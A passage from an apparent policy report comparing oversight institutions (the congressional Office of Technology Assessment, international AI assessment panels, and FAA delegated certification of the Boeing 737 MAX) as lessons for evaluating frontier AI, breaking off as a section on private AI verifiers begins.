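Congress ordered the third report, *SDI* (1988), by law, asking whether SDI was feasible, whether it could survive an attack and whether anyone could write its software. The Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel for the report had 18 members, including executives from the defence contractors Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and well-known critics of SDI such as the physicist Richard Garwin. The chief scientist of the SDI programme attended as an observer.

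OTA presented the programme's case seriously. For example, it explained "adaptive preferential defense", which means waiting to see which targets face the fewest warheads and defending those first. Suppose that 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets. Half of the targets face one warhead each, half face three, and the defender has 1,000 perfect interceptors. If the defender fires at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through. About 250 of the lightly attacked targets survive, along with about 62 of the others, since all three of their warheads must be stopped, for a total of about 312. If the defender covers the lightly attacked targets first, all 500 survive, and the remaining 500 interceptors can save another 166, for a total of 666, more than twice as many. But the defender has to be able to tell warheads from decoys, and OTA noted that nobody had shown this was possible.

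OTA estimated that the first version of the system, if built on an optimistic schedule in the late 1990s, might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. It was more worried about the software. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair, but a missile defence would face its first realistic test in a nuclear war. OTA saw a significant probability that the system would then suffer a "catastrophic failure", which it defined as losing at least 90% of its performance. It printed this finding alongside a reply from SDI officials, who said that adequate testing would be possible and that the military had fielded other systems without testing them completely.

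OTA made no recommendation in the report. It offered Congress five options, from accepting the programme's plan for phased deployment to returning to a modest research effort. Press coverage was blunter, and the Los Angeles Times headline *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* presented a probability as a certainty.

Congress asked for the study in December 1985, and OTA delivered a classified version at the end of August 1987. OTA and the Pentagon then argued for months over what the public could read, and the unclassified version came out in May 1988, about 29 months after the request. The Pentagon never cleared the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system, so OTA printed their tables of contents and summarised the conclusions without the supporting analysis. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic were in a similar position.

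The attacks continued in 1988, when Senator Jesse Helms said that OTA was obsessed with proving Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative wrong. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed OTA's software finding. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later defended OTA, saying it had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

After the 1984 dispute, OTA began working out a joint security review with the Pentagon, and its later SDI reports had panels and board approval. OTA's effect on policy is hard to isolate. According to The New Atlantis, the 1988 report gave Democrats arguments for scaling SDI back, and the United States never deployed the first-phase system that OTA assessed. But for years Congress had given SDI less money than the White House wanted, and the Soviet Union was about to collapse. OTA probably strengthened a congressional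 majority that already doubted SDI.

### Neutrality as a survival strategy

The political scientist Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that, contrary to a common assumption, experts who work close to politicians don't always end up serving one side. He used OTA as his main test and concluded that it depends on the structure of the institution. An adviser with one boss, such as a president, gains by giving that boss useful arguments. An agency that serves Congress has many bosses who disagree, and several of them can hurt it. If OTA had backed one party's position, it would have won some friends but given the other party a reason to cut its budget. Its safest course was therefore to refuse to take sides, whatever the staff privately believed.

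Bimber's theory offers a way out of Gailmard and Patty's dilemma, in which the officials who work to become experts are the ones with strong views. OTA's staff had strong views too. Peterson was an avowed environmentalist, and the manager of the missile defence assessments had written a book sceptical of laser weapons. Bimber argues that such people can still produce balanced reports because the institution punishes unbalanced ones.

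The theory that an evenly divided board made OTA neutral doesn't fully explain the office's early years. The board was evenly divided from the start, yet it didn't prevent the fight over patronage in 1977. The divided board gave OTA a reason to be neutral, but the office also needed a director who controlled hiring, and perhaps a frightening scandal, before it acted on that reason.

The strategy worked for more than a decade. A joint project of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the more centrist Brookings Institution reported in 1991 that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. But people have little reason to fight for an office that tries not to disappoint anyone. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) discusses the historian Gregory Kunkle's warning that OTA, by dodging controversy to seem unbiased, "risks becoming invisible".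 *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay in OTA's archive, argues that the way the office had answered its first critics limited how it could defend itself when Republicans moved to close it.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising a smaller government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA closed on September 29, 1995. Participants and historians have given at least four explanations for the closure.

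Cost, the official reason for closing OTA, is a weak explanation. The federal government spent about $1.5 trillion that year, roughly 70,000 times OTA's budget. Amo Houghton, a Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed moving most of its analysts into the Congressional Research Service, which would have cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and eliminated 50 of 190 jobs. The final law didn't include the transfer, so saving money can't have been the only aim. Closing OTA was more useful as a symbol. According to Physics Today (2001), the new leaders wanted to show they were serious by cutting Congress first, and a small, fairly independent science agency was an easy target.

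A fairer complaint was that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said that its reports too often arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. A full study commonly took eighteen months. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that AI models can handle would grow about 32-fold in that time. OTA also gave briefings, testimony and shorter papers, which reached committees faster. Its defenders argued that many of the long reports stayed useful for years, and the polygraph study is a good example.

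Partisanship mattered to some Republicans. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, and OTA's critics saw its missile defence reports as liberal politics presented as science. The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA* instead blames the critics' ideology, arguing that OTA's work on subjects such as missile defence offended people with fixed beliefs. But Republicans on OTA's board fought to save the office, including Senator Ted Stevens, who had worried in 1984 that taking on missile defence might lead to its destruction.

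Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, gave a different reason. He praised OTA's staff but said that the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office and the National Academies could do the same work. They did not fully replace OTA. Congress doubled its requests to the National Academies to 59 in 1997 and 1998, but within a few years they fell to about 22 per Congress. The General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), didn't produce its first technology assessment until 2002. Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* summarises a study of committee witnesses, which found that committees that had relied on OTA could no longer attract the same level of experts from research organisations.

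The best explanation for why Congress chose OTA over other targets is that the office lacked strong defenders. It had made some determined opponents over missile defence, while most members who valued it had other priorities in 1995. Its neutrality had protected it from attacks by one party or the other, but helped little when the majority wanted something to cut. One closure is too little evidence to tell how much each factor contributed. Bimber's view and the partisan one are also compatible, because an office can be neutral on most subjects and still make lasting enemies on one.

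Since no agency took over the team, its staff scattered. Some continued in related work, including Peter Blair, a former assistant director, who went to the National Academies and later wrote a history of the office. Volunteers and universities preserved OTA's reports, which anyone can still read online, but the team's working relationships and practised way of handling a divided committee were lost.

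### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created OTA, so the office could reopen if Congress funded it and appointed a new board. Every serious attempt has failed to get funding. In 2004 the House rejected a $30 million plan for a technology assessment centre inside GAO. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the final spending law left the money out.

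The disagreement over reviving OTA is partly about whether the political conditions that produced it still hold. Cato Unbound argues that OTA was created when both parties wanted to check the president, and that a revival backed mostly by Democrats would look partisan from the start. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study its need for scientific advice, declined to evaluate a revival, noting that Congress had chosen for two decades to build up GAO instead. The academy recommended expanding GAO's work and adding a small office to help committees recruit scientific advisers and use the advice they receive.

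That last proposal addresses a problem that a new OTA alone wouldn't solve. Congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, so fewer people are available to read a long report and turn it into a bill.

### The offices that exist now

OTA had more success as a model abroad. Delegations from about 25 countries visited it in 1983, according to Common Dreams (2006), and the British and German parliaments set up their own offices. The four best-known such offices today are GAO's science and technology team, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), and the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA).

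| Office | Size | Who runs it | Who chooses subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO science and technology team (2019) | More than 100 staff | Career officials. The president appoints GAO's head for 15 years, with Senate approval, after a commission of congressional leaders suggests names | Committees, laws passed by Congress, and GAO itself |
| POST (1989) | Roughly 20 staff, plus doctoral students on short placements | Parliamentary officials, under a board of MPs, peers and outside scientists | The board |
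| TAB (1990) | About a dozen researchers | The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, under five-year contracts | The Bundestag's research committee, normally by agreement between the parties |
| STOA (1987) | Small secretariat; outside researchers write most studies | A panel of members of the European Parliament | The panel |

GAO is the only one of the four with a staff close to OTA's in size. Its technology work grew slowly, through instructions attached to yearly spending bills, and it published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. GAO mainly audits how government programmes spend their money. This gives its technology team a protection that OTA lacked, because members of Congress who care little about science still need the auditors. Even so, in 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though the final law kept it roughly level.

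The British and German offices are more modest and more sheltered. The British office, POST, began with charitable money, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its short briefings take months instead of years, and its doctoral students bring fresh knowledge but soon leave. The German office, TAB, has a contract that puts its researchers in a university with its own reputation to protect, so a parliamentary party can't fill the office with its aides. But the Bundestag can put the contract out to tender when it expires, which gives TAB a reason to avoid offending the committee that awards it.

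All four have written about AI. GAO's April 2025 assessment covered the environmental and human effects of generative AI and found that companies generally didn't report how much energy and water their models used. POST published a briefing on the policy implications of AI in January 2024. TAB published a study of ChatGPT and similar language models in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, so a technology assessment doesn't have to take two years. STOA's best-known AI studies date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and include a general introduction to AI and an analysis of how EU data protection law applies to it.

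None of the four offices evaluates frontier models itself. Their analysts read published research, interview experts and companies, and lay out options. That is often enough for questions about jobs, energy or privacy. But finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended network requires testing, and the offices have to get those results from a developer or a testing institute. When companies didn't give GAO the facts it needed on energy and water, it could only report that they were missing.

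The United States still has no central body for technology assessment. Sadowski and Guston, in *Technology Assessment in the USA*, argue that after OTA closed, the work was spread among organisations with few connections between them, much as it had been before 1972. GAO has grown since they wrote, but it also has to handle audit requests from committees across Congress.

### Assessment shared between states

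A small country can't afford its own OTA for AI, and even large countries duplicate each other's reviews of the research. Two newer bodies share this work among countries.

Governments agreed to commission the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. A panel of representatives nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Governments have much more control over the UN climate panel's reports, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team has more independence, but the governments whose officials reviewed the text are less committed to it.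 The United States declined to back the second edition.

The International AI Safety Report has had trouble keeping up with its subject. The first edition covers evidence up to early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for o3 that were so much better than those of earlier models that Bengio added a note about them before publication in January 2025. A yearly report had proved too slow, so his team published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, before the second full edition in February 2026. Like the parliamentary offices, the team runs no tests of its own and depends on published results, including those of the testing institutes.

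Its clearest known use is in California. A group of academics whom the governor had asked for advice on frontier AI published a report in June 2025 that drew on the international report's classification of risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The state passed a law on frontier AI that September, and its supporters cited the academics' advice. A shared assessment can influence legislation in this way, but the law might have been the same without it, because the academics relied on many sources and the state senator behind the law had been working on AI safety since before the international report existed.

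The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce one summary report a year, which may describe evidence and risks but not prescribe policy. Its remit excludes military uses of AI. Each report informs a meeting of governments, the first in Geneva in July 2026 and the next in New York in 2027.

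The UN panel answers the objection that the group behind the Bengio report, formed at a British summit, speaks mainly for rich countries. But the nearly 200 governments that can now claim some ownership of the panel's work have much less in common than the twelve members of Congress on OTA's board. If Bimber is right, the panel's members will be under strong pressure to be neutral. Like OTA, they will also risk writing reports that no government objects to and none feels obliged to use.

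## Delegated certification in aviation: the FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Technology assessment offices can only advise, so politicians can ignore them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has much more influence, because no manufacturer can sell an airliner there until the FAA has certified it. But the manufacturers' employees make most of the technical findings behind each certificate, on the FAA's behalf.

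Investigators have studied delegated certification most closely in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. The report harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but an international panel and the Transportation Department's own watchdog agreed with it on most of the main facts.

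### Why the FAA delegates

Boeing and the FAA divided the certification of the 737 MAX into about 90 plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the design met the rules. The law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside government. The agency has done so for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same.

Even with unlimited staff, the FAA would have a reason to delegate. An engineer who has spent years designing a flight-control system understands it better than an official reading about it for the first time, and this gap has widened as aircraft have become more complex.

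For decades the FAA delegated mainly to individuals, known as "designated engineering representatives", whom it appointed itself. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a particular contact at the FAA. One former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. But the FAA seldom dismissed anyone, and in one case it took more than three years to remove a representative whose work it was worried about.

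### How Organization Designation Authorization works

In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it had fully implemented by 2009. Under this system, the FAA authorises a company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to make findings for the FAA. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, whom the FAA called authorized representatives during the MAX programme. Boeing appointed them with little FAA involvement, paid their salaries and supervised them.

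The change also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, which spared the specialists many routine questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA had convened with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that these internal layers prevented representatives from freely raising concerns with the FAA.

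To certify a new design, Boeing proposes certification plans, and the FAA decides which plans and documents to review itself. Boeing's engineers then do the analyses and tests meant to show that the design complies with regulations. If the FAA has delegated an item, an authorized representative at Boeing checks this evidence and formally finds that the design complies; otherwise, an FAA engineer does. The FAA reviews a selection of the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft Boeing builds then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can also delegate issuing these certificates to Boeing.

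The FAA intended to delegate certification of low-risk and well-understood items and to keep anything safety-critical or new. But in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA also can't keep certification of a new feature unless it knows the feature is new, and early in a project most of what it knows comes from the manufacturer.

Audits should catch what this sorting misses, but in 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the FAA had no reliable way to work out how many people it needed to oversee ODA companies. The problems FAA inspectors recorded were often paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that audits done months or years after a finding were unlikely to catch an unsafe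 design. They also complained that the office overseeing Boeing focused on the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight.

The FAA already had reason to doubt the independence of Boeing's unit. In a 2015 settlement of 13 enforcement cases, it made Boeing agree that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement.

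### How MCAS grew

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing wanted the MAX quickly to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. It also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which airlines would have had to pay for. The FAA certified the MAX by amending the 737's existing type certificate, so its review focused on what Boeing had changed.

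One change was the engines, which were larger and sat in a different position, so the aircraft handled differently when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too large. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

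Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military refuelling tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing cited the test in internal documents for years but never reported it to the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

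The following June, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorized representative agreed. The committee accepted that this description was technically accurate and that Boeing did give the FAA some information about MCAS, including some that presented it as new. But the description made it easier for the FAA to overlook a feature that no commercial airliner had used before. FAA staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on unusual or difficult aspects of the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

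Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and to move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Early in 2016 its test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On March 30 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the G-force condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger the system. If the false reading continued, MCAS could start again a few seconds after the pilots corrected its last movement.

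Boeing didn't update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change at low speeds. Meanwhile the FAA increased the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013, about a third, to 79 of 91, or 87%, by November 2016. The FAA had at first kept the safety analysis of the stabilizer, one of the main documents dealing with MCAS, but in December 2016 it let Boeing approve that too. In January 2017 it rejected a safety analysis of the automatic flight controls, which also covered MCAS, because of errors, then left Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

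### Who knew about the change

A few hours after Boeing approved the more powerful MCAS, Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed had not heard about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether Forkner had. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecuted.

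Some FAA staff did know about the redesign, as the committee found when it traced the information through the agency's Seattle offices.

| FAA office | Its job | Did it know MCAS had become more powerful? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding what training pilots need | Not until after the first crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's representatives | Not until after the first crash |
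| Aircraft Certification Office | Flying test flights with Boeing's pilots | Yes, but it didn't tell the other two |

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the design change many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both claims may be true, but Boeing gave the FAA the information in scattered pieces, and no one at the agency was responsible for putting them together.

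Boeing's representatives had noticed the most dangerous weaknesses in MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect the system. In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activation. Boeing reviewed the second concern, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments. Neither concern reached the FAA. The representatives broke no clear rule by not telling the FAA, because their formal task was to judge compliance, and a dangerous design could still comply. After the crashes, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues that Boeing had to fix.

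### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali with a newly installed angle-of-attack sensor that was giving false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and the plane landed safely in Jakarta. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log.

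The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times as they fought to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Pilots had not known that MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from their manual.

The FAA then ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond when the stabilizer moves by itself. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, even though its own analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European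 Union and Canada had done so.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated the risk themselves and their managers still decided to accept it for a few months, so delegation had little to do with the agency's response.

### Overseers and pressure

The FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, or roughly 62 for each FAA engineer. The panel also found that the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and that some of them were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness work. The inspector general counted 42 staff in the office.

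Delegation would save nothing if each representative had an FAA engineer watching, so a high ratio of representatives to engineers doesn't by itself prove failure. But these engineers also had their own certification work to do. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel concluded that too few FAA specialists worked on the MAX's new design and that those who did knew too little about MCAS.

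In November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. The two managers who had run the MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the results but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem. The international panel also found signs of undue pressure on the representatives.

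FAA staff also felt pressure from industry. In a 2019–2020 survey by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation for the agency, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to a knife fight in which the FAA's side had toy guns. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff in the wider safety organisation replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, 69% of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

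FAA staff complained about their own managers. The House committee found that senior FAA officials had overruled the agency's specialists and accepted Boeing's position on rudder cables on the 737 MAX and on lightning protection on the 787, another Boeing airliner. The specialists had done their job in both cases, so hiring more of them would not have changed the result.

### The case for delegation

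Defenders of the system point to its safety record. In the 20 years before the Lion Air crash, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%. Only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018. After the second MAX crash, Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, still cited that single death in 90 million flights.

The record is weak evidence for ODA. Airliners stay in service for decades, so most of those flights were on aircraft that the FAA had certified before ODA existed. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the death rate. Boeing developed both the 787 and the 737 MAX under ODA, and the FAA had to ground both. It grounded the 787 after lithium batteries caught fire in 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, blamed an incomplete safety assessment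 by Boeing and the FAA's failure to notice the gap. Two aircraft are too few for a statistical comparison, but in both cases Boeing had assessed a new technology badly and the FAA had not understood it well enough.

The cost argument is stronger. Elwell told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, but Congress would have had to find the FAA's money every year, including the many years in which nothing went wrong. Few of the FAA's critics wanted to end delegation altogether. The dispute was mainly about the most critical and novel systems, which the FAA could have certified itself for a small fraction of Elwell's figure.

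Some defenders also argue that the certification process was sound. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts whether treating the MAX as a completely new aircraft would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was wrong. The DOT Office of Inspector General agreed in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models and that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee saw the two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the rules themselves were flawed.

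### What delegation does to the regulator's own skill

Engineers learn to judge safety analyses by working through many of them. If a company's employees make nearly all the findings, the regulator's engineers get little of this practice, but they still have to decide whether the findings are right. The international panel suspected that this had happened with the MAX. It said that the FAA engineers reviewing the aircraft might have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had been so little involved. According to AIN's aviation news report *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed the work Boeing proposed to do on MCAS.

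The best support for this explanation is that the FAA's test pilots knew about the more powerful MCAS. The FAA still did test flying with its own people, so they saw the new version in use. The offices that worked mainly from Boeing's documents had no comparable way to find out. However, the pilots' knowledge didn't help the officials responsible for training or oversight, so hands-on work is not enough if an agency fails to share what it learns.

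Delegation can also worsen the shortage of engineers that leads to it. When the agency delegates more because it has too few engineers, those who remain get less practice and probably less interesting work, so skilled people have less reason to join or stay. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials invest in expertise partly because it gives them more say over decisions. An FAA engineer who mostly supervises other people's findings, and whose managers may overrule the few findings the engineer still makes, gets much less of that reward. One employee told MITRE's researchers that the agency had no respect for a culture of expertise built up over years.

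None of the investigators published how many engineers left the FAA each year, or compared their skills before and after 2005. The evidence shows that the office had too few experienced people, but not how much of the shortage delegation caused. Tight budgets and better pay at Boeing could also have caused it. The FAA clearly kept transferring work to Boeing without first making sure that it had enough skilled people to check that work. In 2021, after the crashes, the inspector general found that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Bloomberg's *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*.

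Boeing still employed many engineers who understood flight controls, and some had asked the right questions. So delegation can preserve a country's expertise while the government loses the ability to use it independently.

### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It restored part of the older system by requiring the FAA to approve new members of a company's ODA unit individually. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It prohibits companies from interfering with their representatives and gives those representatives FAA advisers to consult. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical design features.

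These rules directly address what went wrong with MCAS. Rebuilding the FAA's expertise was a smaller part of the act, which authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists. The annual amount is 1.5% of Elwell's estimate for doing all certification in-house.

Better rules couldn't quickly change the relationship between Boeing and the FAA. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests the FAA ran as part of returning the MAX to service, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported the inspector general's view that "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the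 act found that Boeing had made its ODA unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against members through decisions on pay and layoffs.

### The door plug, and the return of Boeing's powers

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely and nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing mainly for poor training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also faulted the FAA for failing to deal effectively with Boeing's repeated problems in keeping such records.

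This was a manufacturing fault, whereas MCAS was a design fault. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft from Boeing in 2019, and was still issuing all of them when Boeing delivered this one in October 2023. But an inspector checking a finished aircraft can't see bolts behind a cabin wall, so taking over the last check had not made the FAA more likely to find the error. A later audit by the inspector general found that weaknesses in the FAA's systems still limited its ability to find and resolve production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

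The FAA has since returned the powers it took away, though it has kept a limit on production.

| Date | Power over airworthiness certificates | Limit on 737 MAX production |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FAA takes over for the 737 MAX | None |
| 2022 | FAA takes over for the 787 as well, citing poor production quality | None |
| January 2024 | No change | 38 a month, after the door-plug accident |
| Autumn 2025 | Boeing and the FAA take alternate weeks for both models | 42 a month |
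| July 2026 | Boeing issues all certificates for both models | 47 a month |

The alternating weeks were a simple experiment. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that over eight months the FAA saw similar production-quality findings whether Boeing or FAA inspectors issued the certificates. This is good evidence that Boeing's staff weren't passing aircraft that the FAA would have stopped. However, Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the test couldn't reveal defects that both sides overlooked, as they had the missing bolts.

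As Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, the FAA plans to use the inspectors' time to look for defects earlier in manufacturing. That makes sense after the door-plug accident, provided the FAA moves the inspectors to the factory floor and doesn't just cut their number.

The FAA never ended Boeing's role in certifying designs, but its closer scrutiny since 2020 has probably added to some delays. In July 2026 the smaller MAX 7 and larger MAX 10 were still waiting for approval, more than nine years after the FAA approved the first MAX, although technical problems also delayed them.

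### Where the comparison with AI fails

People who want private verifiers to check frontier AI models, or who point to the EU's use of private "notified bodies" to certify products, often draw on the experience of industries such as aviation. The comparison between aviation and AI is weakest on standards. A Boeing representative judges a design against detailed written requirements that regulators have refined over decades. One is that any catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance interprets as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can often estimate whether a design meets this requirement because they have long records of how parts fail.

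Frontier AI has no comparable standard. There is no agreed limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack, and no accepted way to calculate the chance that it will behave dangerously in use. A time horizon measures what a model can do but doesn't establish how much capability is too much. An AI company employee with powers like those of a Boeing representative would have to help decide what the standard meant while applying it, which would leave far more room for the employer's interests to influence the decision.

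Aviation's standards are less settled for new technology. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports an international panel's finding that the FAA's requirements were not keeping up with the growing complexity of aircraft systems. No rules covered the lithium batteries Boeing wanted to use in the 787, so the FAA wrote nine special conditions for that aircraft, but the batteries still caught fire. The FAA's troubles with new technology are therefore a better guide to AI than its long safety record with familiar designs.

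Other differences make AI harder to certify than aircraft. Once the FAA has approved an aircraft design, the manufacturer needs approval for any significant change, whereas AI developers update their models often and users connect them to new tools. Air crashes are public, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, but a harm that an AI system contributes to may never come to light. The FAA can also keep an aircraft out of the air, while no US agency has a general power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

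The FAA had experienced engineers before it began to delegate so much. A government that delegated AI evaluation today would often do so before it had such a staff, and its recruits would then have few chances to learn. But repeating a company's test of an AI model usually costs far less than test-flying an airliner, so an agency with access to the model and a few people able to run the tests could check some of the company's most important findings itself.

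## Private verifiers of frontier AI

A private verifier is an outside company or nonprofit that checks an AI developer's models or practices against a standard. At Boeing, by contrast, the company's own employees judged whether its aircraft met the rules. A government could license private verifiers to get expert checks without hiring all the experts itself. In September 2026, California passed a law to license verifiers, and it has until 2028 to write the licensing criteria. Meanwhile, private evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms they negotiated with the companies.

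### How licensing would work

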